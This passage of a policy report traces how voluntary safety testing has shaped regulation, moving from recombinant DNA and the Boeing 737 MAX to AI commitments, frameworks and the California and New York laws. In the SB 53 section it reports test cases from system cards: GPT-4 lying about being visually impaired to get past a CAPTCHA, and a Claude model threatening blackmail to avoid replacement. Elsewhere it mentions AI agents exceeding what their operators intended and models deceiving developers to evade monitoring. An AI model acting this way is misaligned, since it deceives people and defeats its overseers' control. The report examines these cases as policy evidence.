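The evidence and the lobbying are hard to separate because the experts on the risk supplied both. Sullivan, in *Legislative the Laboratories*, found it ironic that several of those who first raised the alarm were by then working to block the strictest provisions. In June 1977, 137 scientists at a research conference signed a letter opposing Kennedy's bill, which would have restricted their own work.

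Jonathan King, a biologist at MIT and a critic of the NIH, accused it of weakening its guidelines "without any scientific criteria whatsoever", according to Chira's *Red Tape and DNA*. The order of events gave him some support, since the NIH relaxed the rules in January 1979 and published a plan for a formal programme of risk assessment only that April. But the relaxed view of the risks held up. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* notes that three decades of this research had produced no new epidemic germ by accident.

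Some of the lobbying was *for* a law. After the Cambridge moratorium, Harvard wanted a federal law that would override state and local ones (preemption). It formed Friends of DNA with two other universities, and the group sent a newsletter to about 75 universities and hired a lobbyist. An aide quoted in The Harvard Crimson's *Playing to Win* called the House bill "the Harvard bill in dressed-up form". In the Senate, Kennedy wanted towns to be free to set stricter rules. The House and Senate bills therefore disagreed on the point Harvard cared about most, and the National Library of Medicine blames divisions of this kind for Congress's failure to pass a law.

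I would not put much weight on the preemption fight, because a much simpler bill also failed. In January 1980 Senator Adlai Stevenson proposed only that people not covered by the NIH guidelines notify the government of their work, and Congress took no action. By then there was probably too little demand left to pass even a very light law.

This is partly because the guidelines already covered nearly all academic research, so a law would mainly have extended them to private laboratories, and there were few of those. The National Library of Medicine says that federal agencies used existing powers to make these companies comply, while Johnson, writing in 1982, says that most had decided to comply voluntarily. Either way, a law would have added little, and few people would have campaigned for one.

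One episode counts against the idea that weak self-governance leads to stricter rules. In the autumn of 1977, senators questioned researchers from the University of California, San Francisco, who had cloned the insulin gene using a carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. The researchers later destroyed the clones and started again, and the NIH learned of the breach from a journalist. Senator Stevenson warned them that if regulation followed, they would have brought it on all their colleagues. The breach was embarrassing and came in the middle of the debate, but nobody was hurt, and the bills kept getting weaker.

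Laws could also pass outside Washington. Scheffler counts ninety communities in Greater Boston with their own rules by 2024, and finds that biotechnology companies came to like these rules because a town with settled rules was a safer place to build. Britain made notification compulsory in 1978 under its existing workplace-safety law. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* reports that research organisations in West Germany defeated a proposed law in 1980, but *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* dates a binding German law to 1990, along with two European directives. If the scientists prevented regulation, they did so most completely at the US federal level, and in Germany they may only have delayed it.

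### How Boeing came to check its own airliner

American aviation law starts with the strictest kind of duty, barring a manufacturer from selling a new airliner for passenger service until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified the design. But the FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part itself, and since the 1950s Congress has let it delegate some of the work to private individuals, including the manufacturer's employees.

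For a long time the FAA chose those employees one by one. In 2005 it created a scheme that let it authorise a whole company instead, and the company then picked the staff who would act on the FAA's behalf. These staff judged whether their employer's design met the rules, while the same employer paid them and set their deadlines. In October 2018 Congress passed a law pressing the FAA to delegate still more. Manufacturers had argued that delegation saved time and let the FAA concentrate on the riskiest questions. That argument is reasonable if the FAA can tell which questions are the riskiest.

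The FAA approved the first 737 MAX in March 2017. It was the twelfth variant of the 737, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020), and Boeing sought an amended certificate instead of a new one. Boeing also wanted airlines to be able to move their pilots to the MAX without simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if its pilots needed any.

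The MAX's larger engines, mounted further forward, tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing added software known as MCAS, which moved part of the tail to push the nose back down. MCAS was originally designed to work only in rare high-speed manoeuvres, but Boeing extended it to lower speeds and let it move the tail about four times as far. It relied on a single sensor, so one fault could make it push the nose down when there was no need, and do so again after the pilots had corrected it.

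### What the tests assumed

Boeing's safety analysis considered what would happen if the software misfired. It assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds, in line with FAA guidance. In 2012, however, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. House investigators later found that Boeing had not shared this finding with the FAA.

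The simulator tests also left out much of what a real failure would involve. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, found in 2019 that Boeing had simulated the unwanted movement of the tail but not the broken sensor that would cause it. In flight, the broken sensor would also set off a false stall warning and make the instruments show conflicting speeds and altitudes. Pilots would have to identify the underlying problem amid several alarms, and the tests had not measured how long that took.

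The FAA staff who decided what pilots needed to learn did not know that Boeing had extended the software to low speeds, and they agreed to leave the software out of the pilots' manual. In a January 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived this group, although a jury later acquitted one of the two of fraud. Other FAA staff knew more about the change, but the agency did not combine what its staff knew.

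Boeing recorded the worst result of its testing, but in a form that no outsider could read. Its testing therefore doesn't meet this report's definition of documented safety testing for that crucial result.

### Two crashes and a new law

A Lion Air MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed near Addis Ababa in March 2019, killing 157 (Lincoln Daily News, *Boeing, FAA failures to blame for 737 MAX crashes*). In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading triggered the software. Between the crashes, the FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet might suffer about fifteen more fatal accidents over its lifetime, but it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on an update. After the second crash, many other countries grounded the MAX before the FAA did.

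The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure opened its investigation within days and published its report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), eighteen months later. The committee blamed faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by Boeing's managers, and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". Its findings also included pressure to keep up production, according to Business Jet Traveler. The chairman, Peter DeFazio, said on the day of publication that a bill to reform certification would soon follow, according to Raw Story's *US House probe of 737 MAX finds 'disturbing pattern' of Boeing failures* (2020).

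Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act that December, as part of a spending bill. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew, and face penalties if they knowingly withhold such information. The FAA must review a company's assumptions about how pilots will behave before it delegates findings on critical design features. It must also approve each employee who acts on its behalf at the large manufacturers. Other provisions protect whistleblowers and penalise managers who unduly pressure those employees.

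The law is stricter about what companies must disclose and who checks it, but it kept delegation, so Boeing's staff still do certification work, with more supervision. An expert panel created by the Act reported in 2024 that Boeing's arrangements still left room for retaliation against those employees. The Act also barred the certification of new airliners without modern crew-alerting systems after two years, but in December 2022, with two versions of the MAX still awaiting approval, Congress lifted that deadline in return for other safety improvements.

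This is a very clear case of provoking stricter regulation. Congress was loosening the system three weeks before the first crash and tightened it after the second. The flawed testing seems very unlikely to have produced the law without the deaths, since the worst simulator result had existed since 2012. But the testing did affect the law's contents. Investigators had found a hidden system, an untested assumption about pilots, and employees under pressure, and Congress wrote provisions to address each.

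### How far the two cases apply to AI

The cases differ in who could examine the evidence. Biologists argued about E. coli in open meetings, and the NIH published thousands of pages of letters, drafts and transcripts. This let King and other critics challenge the case for relaxing the rules, which had been made by people with an interest in the research. In the Boeing case, the regulator depended on the company to disclose the result that counted against it.

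The two cases differ just as much in whether the feared harm occurred and in who took part. Nearly the whole field of molecular biology joined the pause, which fits the finding from the environmental experiments that industry-wide participation weakens demand for a law most. In aviation, every manufacturer already faced the same certification rules, and one company's failure still led to stricter rules for its American competitors too. We can't tell how much each difference mattered from only two cases that differ in all these ways. My guess is that harm mattered most, because Congress punished the MAX failure but not the San Francisco breach.

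The biggest obstacle to using gene splicing as a model for AI is that the NIH paid for most of the gene-splicing research, so it could enforce its guidelines without a new law by threatening to withdraw grants. Frontier AI companies get their money from investors and customers, and no single funder can make all of them follow a safety framework. They are more like the private gene-splicing laboratories of 1977, which were the main gap that Congress was trying to close.

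The biologists were also lucky with their results. The more they studied the standard laboratory strain, the safer it looked, and they were still using the same strain a year later. AI companies test a new model every few months, and in some areas, such as virology and hacking, the results have become more worrying. Legislators may learn little about the next model from a reassuring result about the last one. Without evidence that the danger is shrinking, AI companies would have to rely on their restraint alone, and the biologists' restraint did not keep their critics from going to Congress.

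The MAX case is an imperfect guide for a different reason. Boeing's employees applied legal standards that the FAA had developed over decades, whereas most AI testing has no comparable standard that a system could fail. The case is most relevant to proposals for mandatory audits or approval before release, where a government short of experts would be tempted to let developers' staff do the checking.

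Investigators could also find out fairly quickly what had gone wrong with the MAX, because airliners carry flight recorders. If someone used an AI model to plan an attack, it might take years to work out how much the model had helped, and legislators could easily disagree about whether its testing was at fault.

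## The 2023 White House commitments and the executive order that followed

On 21 July 2023, seven AI companies promised the Biden administration that they would test their models before release. Nothing forced them to keep the promise, since they did not depend on federal grants, as the gene-splicing biologists had. President Biden issued a binding executive order in October, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The leading companies continued testing throughout, including after the revocation.

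### What the companies promised

The seven companies that made the commitments were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The full text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, lists eight promises. The first is red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find what could go wrong. Companies would use both their own staff and outside experts to test for dangers including weapons, hacking and models copying themselves. They would share information about new dangers with one another and with governments. They would also publish a report on each significant new model, including the safety tests they had run, but could leave out details too dangerous to publish.

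The other promises were to protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), reward outsiders who report flaws, mark AI-generated sound and images, study risks to society, and build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple signed in July 2024. These companies made no new promises, but the White House changed which models the commitments covered. The July 2023 wording covered only models more powerful than any yet released, so a company behind the leaders could have released new models without having promised to test them. The September wording covered any model more powerful than the company's own best.

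The companies intended to keep the promises until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, so they accepted, at least on paper, that a law might replace the promises. The clause does not specify whose regulations would count.

### The promises and the order compared

In Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, President Biden directed the Commerce Department to require reports from developers under the Defense Production Act, an existing law on industry and national defence. The table compares the commitments with the order's reporting rules, as printed in the Federal Register (2023).

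| | The promises | Executive Order 14110 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | None | A legal duty |
| Models covered | Stronger than any released model (July) or than the company's own best (September) | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if mainly on biological sequence data |
| Red-teaming | Internal and external | Report the results |
| Dangers named | Biological, chemical and radiological risks, hacking, control of physical systems, self-replication, bias | Biological weapons, hacking, influence on real or virtual events, self-replication |
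| Who gets the results | The public, apart from dangerous details | The federal government |
| Model weights | Limit access and guard against insiders | Report who holds them and how the company protects them |
| Training plans and large computing clusters | Nothing | Report both |
| If a model does badly | No stated consequence | Describe any safeguards |

The order is on the second rung of the ladder of duties, because companies had to report results but did not need anyone's approval to release a model. It was stricter than the commitments mainly because it was compulsory. It also applied earlier in a model's development, since companies had to report large training runs while still planning them.

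The order required less in one respect, because it did not tell companies to run tests on the named dangers. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards body, had written guidance on red-teaming, companies had to hand over the results of any such tests they had run. A company that had skipped the tests would have had little to report, so much of the reporting depended on voluntary testing. By October 2024, according to the White House (2024), companies had told the Commerce Department about their test results, training plans and computing clusters.

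### Did the promises prepare the order, fill a gap or head off a law?

The evidence that the promises prepared the order is mostly in the two texts. Both cover self-replication, an unusual worry for a government in 2023, and the stated purpose of the promises was to advance a legal regime for generative AI. But the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the fact sheet announcing the promises, mentions that the administration was already developing an order, so the decision to issue one came first. And since the same White House negotiated the promises and issued the order, the two may look alike because officials wanted the same things in both.

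Wildeford argues in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that a practice should be shown to work on a voluntary basis before the law requires it. This is sensible in general, but the executive order came only fourteen weeks after the commitments, which was hardly enough time to learn how well they worked.

A second possibility is that the promises took the place of legislation that a divided Congress had not passed. In *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer*, Nonnecke (2023) thought they might be the strongest steps available in the US, where party politics often blocks AI legislation. She also thought voluntary disclosure had a legal advantage, because a law forcing companies to open up their data and models might violate their right to free speech. A court had already struck down a Maryland law on disclosing political adverts on free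 speech grounds. Biden's executive order fits this explanation well, since it used an existing statute and needed no vote in Congress.

The commitments may instead have forestalled a law. The Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, had announced a framework for AI legislation, and the law firm Pillsbury described the commitments as a guidepost for the industry until Congress acted. A year later, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* pointed out that there were still no binding federal rules to make companies follow through. It quoted an Amazon executive who called the commitments a foundation for much of the work with policymakers.

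The lack of a law from Congress is consistent with the promises having forestalled one, but also with ordinary deadlock. Neither Nonnecke nor Transformer names a legislator who gave up on a bill because of the promises. Ee and O'Brien wrote in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* (2023) that the promises could become a building block for regulation or an obstacle to it. They plainly did not block the executive order. Deadlock is enough to explain why Congress passed no law, though the promises may have made its inaction easier to accept.

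Voluntary commitments can also make the law stricter without a new statute. Courts often consider what similar companies do when deciding whether a company was negligent, so Wildeford expects that once a voluntary practice is widespread, a company that neglects it could lose a lawsuit. Similarly, Nonnecke said the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, could use the companies' test records as evidence of deceptive or unfair conduct.

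### How well the companies kept their word

A year after the commitments, the companies' testing record was uneven. According to Transformer, Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test for self-replication, although the commitments they had signed mention it. Meta replied that it tested whether its models could hack autonomously, which might be a step towards self-replication. The Washington Post had reported that OpenAI rushed its tests of GPT-4o in a single week.

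Jennifer Wang and colleagues made a much fuller check in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They used the wording of the eight promises to split them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, then scored all sixteen companies. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, as of the end of 2024, showed it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

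OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest with 13%. The overall average was 53%. The original seven signatories averaged 69% and the September group averaged 45%.

Companies scored lowest on securing model weights, with an average of 17% and eleven companies at zero. The second-lowest average was 34%, for rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had red-teamed for all the kinds of danger listed in the commitments, and only they had an arrangement for sharing non-public information with the government.

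A company that scored zero may have done the work without disclosing it. That is quite likely for model weights, since publishing the details of a security system can help thieves. Other scores are too high. Companies that made no audio or images automatically received most of the points for watermarking, which raised that average to 92%. The scores are a better guide to what a legislator could have read than to what companies were doing. They also don't show that the promises changed anyone's behaviour. Every company reported its models' capabilities, for example, but had good commercial reasons to do so anyway.

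The federal government revoked its main AI rule three weeks after the scoring period ended. If weak self-governance reliably led to stricter rules, a record like this should have increased demand for a federal law. Wang's scores came out later, so they could not have influenced the decision, but reports that companies had only partly kept their promises had been public since the previous summer.

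### The rule disappears and the testing goes on

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. It was part of a batch that the revoking order's title calls "Harmful Executive Orders and Actions". Trump left the companies' commitments in place.

Companies continued their safety work after the legal duty to report ended. In February 2025, around an AI summit in Paris, several of them published new or updated safety frameworks. In May 2025, Anthropic adopted stricter safeguards after deciding that its tests could no longer rule out a danger from biological weapons. The order was therefore not the companies' only reason to work on safety. By then they had made other promises, and they could see laws coming in Europe and perhaps in American states.

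A new president revoked the order. Testing had not collapsed beforehand, and no surge of reassuring results had made the order look unnecessary. Voluntary testing was evidently not enough to keep a federal rule in place under a government that did not want one.

This is only one case, and a president can cancel an executive order with a signature. A statute with the same contents would probably have lasted longer. The Congressional Research Service notes that some tasks in Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 resemble those in the Biden order he had revoked, though the new order asks for voluntary access where Biden's required reports. Companies had been testing all along, so the existence of testing cannot explain both the retreat in 2025 and the partial return in 2026. What the tests found and who was in office may be better explanations.

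### The Seoul promises and Britain's missing law

Ee and O'Brien had noted that the 2023 promises did not explain how red-teaming results would affect the decision to release a model. The safety frameworks that companies promised in Seoul in May 2024 partly fixed this, because each was to set out when the company would act on a risk.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had such frameworks. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42 published theirs around the time of the Paris summit, which suggests a public deadline helped. The frameworks had a clearer effect on legislation than the White House promises did, since California, New York and the EU later required companies to write them.

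Britain instead set up a government body, now called the AI Security Institute, to test frontier models. Its findings have been worrying. In *Artificial intelligence update*, a statement to Parliament, AI minister Narayan (2026) reported that the length of hacking tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that the newest models were well above that trend. He also described incidents over the summer in which AI agents went beyond what their operators intended, including one reported by the institute.

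Britain still has no law giving the institute a right to test anything. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published in November, lists what is missing, including statutory access to models, independent verification of companies' safety claims, mandatory incident reporting and a power to stop a dangerous system. The government announced security plans in October, but *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) described the legislative part as "tweaks".

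The institute's access may have weakened the case for a law. Ministers who can already see the newest models gain less from a legal right to see them, and they might lose goodwill by demanding one. Taylor (2026) writes in *The UK's AI Security Institute* that the institute keeps Britain in touch with the United States and China, but is in a delicate position now that calls for regulation are growing. The access explains less well why the government has no power to stop a system, since goodwill does not provide one. Another explanation is economic, as Narayan's statement opens with the benefits the government hopes to get from AI, starting with economic growth. Well over a year of worrying official test results did not produce a statute, and the louder calls for one came after the incidents.

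### Companies revise their own rules

A company can rewrite a voluntary framework whenever it likes. Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Its if-then rules required the company to have stronger safeguards in place if a model passed a certain level of ability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the framework as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection.

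Some of the early revisions were small, but they loosened what Anthropic required of itself. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days late, and it lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six. In May 2025, the month it first needed its stricter security standard, it narrowed the standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic (2026) calls this a minor revision.

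The February 2026 revision was much larger. Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause if it could not make a model safe enough. It also divided its safeguards into those it would adopt whatever its rivals did and those it recommended for the whole industry, and it moved protection against theft by foreign governments into the second group. In return, it promised a public roadmap of safety goals and a risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances.

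Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had hoped evidence of a model crossing a dangerous threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but this mostly did not happen. Its models passed quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Anthropic concluded that its uncertain results made a weak case to outsiders, and that an "anti-regulatory political climate" made them even harder to persuade.

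Anthropic says its framework helped inspire the laws that require such documents. By its own account, then, its written policy had influenced legislation more than its test results had as of early 2026.

Observers disagree about whether the revision weakened the policy. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reported that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments, and that some now considered all such commitments worthless. Semafor reported that an Anthropic executive defended the revision by saying that one-sided promises made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

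Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, were critical at first but became more favourable. They point out that the pause had always been conditional. A footnote in the first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its rules in an extreme emergency, and the second version extended this to any case where a rival was about to pass the same threshold without similar safeguards. They also accept that the old policy gave a company a strong incentive to find that its model had not crossed a threshold, because declaring that it had would mean a costly pause.

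They still expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they worry that others will weaken their commitments too without publishing similar reports. These concerns seem right, because although the existing safeguards remain and outsiders will learn more than before, the policy now does less to restrain future models. Legislators who had counted on the pause as a substitute for a law had no say in its removal.

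OpenAI had already loosened its own framework in April 2025. It had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that under the new framework OpenAI could release "high risk" models with suitable safeguards, and that it said it would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one.

Both companies loosened their rules when a new federal law looked unlikely. This fits the economists' model of forestalling, which predicts that firms restrain themselves less when a law seems less likely. But Anthropic gave a slightly different reason, which was that it could not count on its rivals to match its restraint without a law binding them.

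Events have also had the opposite effect. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI had a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and early tests suggested that its forthcoming model Astra might reach the "critical" level for hacking. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in part of its training, a longer hold on its largest planned run, and new monitoring that uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. No statute had ordered the pause. The company said it would revise its framework again, and in November it let four outside groups, including METR, begin assessments inside the company.

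Anthropic has also slowed down without a pledge to do so. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that on 30 November 2026 the company delayed its next model by six weeks to strengthen protections against unauthorised hacking, and urged the federal government to arrange pauses in training. Its shares rose on the news, Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. That weakens the argument that no company can afford to slow down alone, although a six-week release delay is a much smaller sacrifice than the open-ended halt to training that the old policy had implied.

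## California and New York: from a vetoed testing law to laws on published safety frameworks

In August 2024, three months after companies promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made frameworks and testing compulsory. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, and exactly a year later he signed SB 53, a much lighter bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. New York followed with its RAISE Act. The laws that passed took much of their content from company practice. Some companies also used that practice to argue for a lighter law, but there is less evidence that this persuaded anyone in office.

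### What SB 1047 would have required

California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047, 2024) covered models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and over $100 million to train. It was meant to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage to infrastructure from a cyberattack.

Before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol setting out how the developer would test the model and when it would order a shutdown. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. The bill would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

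From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked each developer's compliance every year, and the developer would have published a redacted version of the audit. Developers would also have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's attorney general.

If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or up to 30% for a repeat violation. The state could also have sued for damages or asked a court to stop a company before any harm happened.

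SB 1047 would have required yearly audits, which puts it on the third rung of the ladder of duties. It did not reach the fourth, which requires permission before release, because the developer would have decided whether the risk was unreasonable, at least until the attorney general challenged that decision in court.

Under the bill, a court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care would have considered whether its protocol was better or worse than those of developers with comparably powerful models. A company's legal position would therefore have depended partly on how carefully its rivals chose to test.

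### How each side used the companies' testing

Wiener cited the companies' promises to present his bill as modest. According to CIO Dive, he said the bill "asks large AI labs to do what they've already committed to doing", which was to test their large models for catastrophic risks.

Some opponents cited the same promises. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024), which urged members of the Assembly to vote no, mentioned that many of the Chamber's members had signed the White House commitments. OpenAI (2024) listed the commitments in its letter to Wiener, together with President Biden's executive order and several bills in Congress. Both presented the commitments as part of a national effort that a patchwork of state laws would hinder, though neither argued outright that companies' testing made a law unnecessary. In a sense, they were using the commitments to forestall a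 state law, but their argument depended on the federal government continuing its work, and President Trump revoked the executive order less than four months after the veto.

Meta argued almost the opposite, that testing was too undeveloped for a law to require it. In a letter, one of its executives objected to "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*.

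Anthropic used its own experience to argue on both sides of the debate over the bill. In July 2024, Anthropic (2024) told the Assembly that it had applied its Responsible Scaling Policy to two major product launches and found it a reasonable burden for any company able to spend $100 million on training a model. It said the bill's protocols seemed broadly similar to that policy and to the frameworks at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. This was good evidence that companies could meet a legal requirement to have a framework.

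But Anthropic also said its framework was unfinished. Its leaders had spent months drafting it, and the first launch still revealed many ambiguities. Anthropic concluded that the state should require companies to publish a protocol and be honest about it, but not decide its contents. It wanted to remove the Frontier Model Division, a proposed state agency, and most of the state's power to sue before a catastrophe. In exchange, it proposed that a company should share liability for a catastrophe if its poor protocol had contributed to it.

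The legislature accepted many of these changes. It dropped the division and narrowed the state's power to enforce the law before harm occurred, but kept the audits and the 72-hour deadline. In August, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, but that it was not certain.

This is the best example in the SB 1047 dispute of company testing leading to a lighter bill. Anthropic had run the tests, so it could tell legislators which demands it considered premature, and several of those were dropped. Other opponents were also pressing for cuts, so Anthropic's experience may not have been decisive. The same August letter also gave a reason for having a law at all, which was that the public and lawmakers could not verify whether companies followed their safety plans or what their tests had found.

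### Why Newsom vetoed it

The prospect of the bill passing set off intense lobbying by the technology industry (Brice, 2024, *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*). In his veto message, Newsom (2024) did not mention the companies' tests, frameworks or promises.

He objected mainly that the bill selected models by size and cost. A smaller, specialised model might be just as dangerous, so the law could give people a false sense of security. It would also apply strict standards to a large model doing the most basic tasks. He noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and warned against curtailing innovation.

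Newsom wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, that safety protocols must be adopted, and that bad actors should face clear and enforceable consequences. He wanted rules based on evidence, and pointed to work by state agencies and the federal AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI. Voluntary testing may have had some indirect influence, since Anthropic expected the institute to draw on its work with AI companies when writing guidance.

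In a reply published by his office, Senator Wiener praised the labs' commitments but said that such promises "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public". He also complained that Newsom had criticised the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far.

On the public record, arguments about innovation and about which models to cover did much more to stop SB 1047 than any reassurance about testing. The governor may also have had reasons he did not make public, and companies may well have cited their testing in private.

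### What the governor's experts recommended

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to work out how the state should regulate frontier models. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank. The group published its final report in June 2025.

The group emphasised transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protection, and independent evaluation. It based its case partly on the tobacco industry, which had concealed what it knew about smoking and cancer. AI companies likewise know more about their models' risks than anyone else, so the group wanted policymakers and outside experts to see that information.

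These proposals were fairly close to what some companies were already doing. When the group published a draft, Anthropic said that many of the draft's recommendations reflected industry best practices that it followed.

AI companies' own test results also helped make the case for a law regulating them. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis for legislators, used OpenAI's and Anthropic's system cards to explain the danger of losing control of AI. In an OpenAI test, GPT-4 got past a CAPTCHA by telling a human worker that it was a person with impaired vision. In an Anthropic test, a Claude model indicated that it would blackmail an engineer over an affair after being told that he was about to replace it. The Office of Senator Wiener also cited the companies' reports of "concerning capability jumps across threat categories".

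### SB 53, duty by duty

SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million, which the law calls large frontier developers. The table compares the law's main duties with what companies were already doing. The table relies on the enacted text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

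| Duty | Relation to existing practice | What the law added |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Copies it | A duty to keep to the framework, and coverage of large developers that had none |
| Review the framework every year and publish any major change | Partly copies it | A written justification within 30 days |
| Publish a report with each new model, summarising risk assessments, their results and any outside testing | Copies it; a system card can satisfy the duty | Large developers can no longer leave these summaries out |
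| Send the state summaries of risks from using models inside the company | Largely new | A confidential report every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company chooses |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | New | A 15-day deadline, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | New as a specific duty | An exception for reasonable statements made in good faith |
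| Protect safety staff who report dangers | Largely new | Legal protection, and an anonymous channel inside each large developer |

The publishing duties apply mostly to large developers. A smaller developer that trains a frontier model must publish only basic facts, such as the model's release date, supported languages and intended uses, but it must still report incidents.

The duty to report critical safety incidents is limited. Theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

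Legislators openly based the law on what companies were already doing. The enacted text includes a finding that the major developers had already made published frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them were reporting consistently or fully enough to protect the public. Anthropic endorsed the bill, writing that it would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". Anthropic's support led to accusations of regulatory capture.

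SB 53 codifies the practice of publishing safety frameworks, and a large developer can now face a penalty for breaking its own. But the law still allows a developer to weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and explains the change. Anthropic removed its commitment to pause a month after the law took effect in January 2026.

### What fell out between the drafts

Earlier versions of SB 53 included independent audits from 2030 and penalties of up to $10 million, according to the committee's analysis. Legislators dropped the audits and cut the maximum penalty to $1 million per violation. They also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and removed the risk assessments of internally used models from the public reports.

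The final laws kept frameworks and reports, which the leading companies already published, but not compulsory audits, which went well beyond normal practice. This fits the conjecture, drawn from the experiments, that voluntary testing helps laws close to current practice and hinders more demanding ones.

It is not strong evidence, though. The committee attributed the cuts to opponents' concerns, and those it printed from business groups had little to do with existing tests. The groups worried about trade secrets, whistleblower rules and a $1 million fine for what might be a paperwork error, and they wanted 60 days to correct a violation before being penalized. A more ordinary explanation is that Wiener had lost one bill to a veto and needed the same governor to sign the next.

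SB 53 also resembles what Anthropic asked for in July 2024. As Anthropic wanted, it lets companies choose the content of their own frameworks, gives them 15 days instead of 72 hours to report incidents, and imposes no whistleblower duties covering contractors. It is lighter than Anthropic's proposal in one respect, since it leaves out the rule on sharing liability after a catastrophe, which Anthropic had described as the core of its plan.

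The final law only partly followed the experts' approach, which Anthropic described as "trust but verify". It requires companies to say how they use outside evaluators and how much those evaluators were involved, but it doesn't require them to use any.

### New York passes a stricter bill and then amends it

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, while California's SB 53 was still pending. Both bills required safety frameworks and incident reports. The New York bill gave companies 72 hours to report an incident and set maximum penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but only California's bill required a report on each new model.

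The New York bill would also have barred a developer from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much as SB 1047 would have. Both rules went beyond requiring publication, because a court might have had to judge whether a company's safeguards were good enough.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators to amend it. The amendments brought it much closer to SB 53 by removing the ban on deployment and cutting the maximum penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York's law is still somewhat stricter than California's, because it kept the 72-hour deadline and added an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

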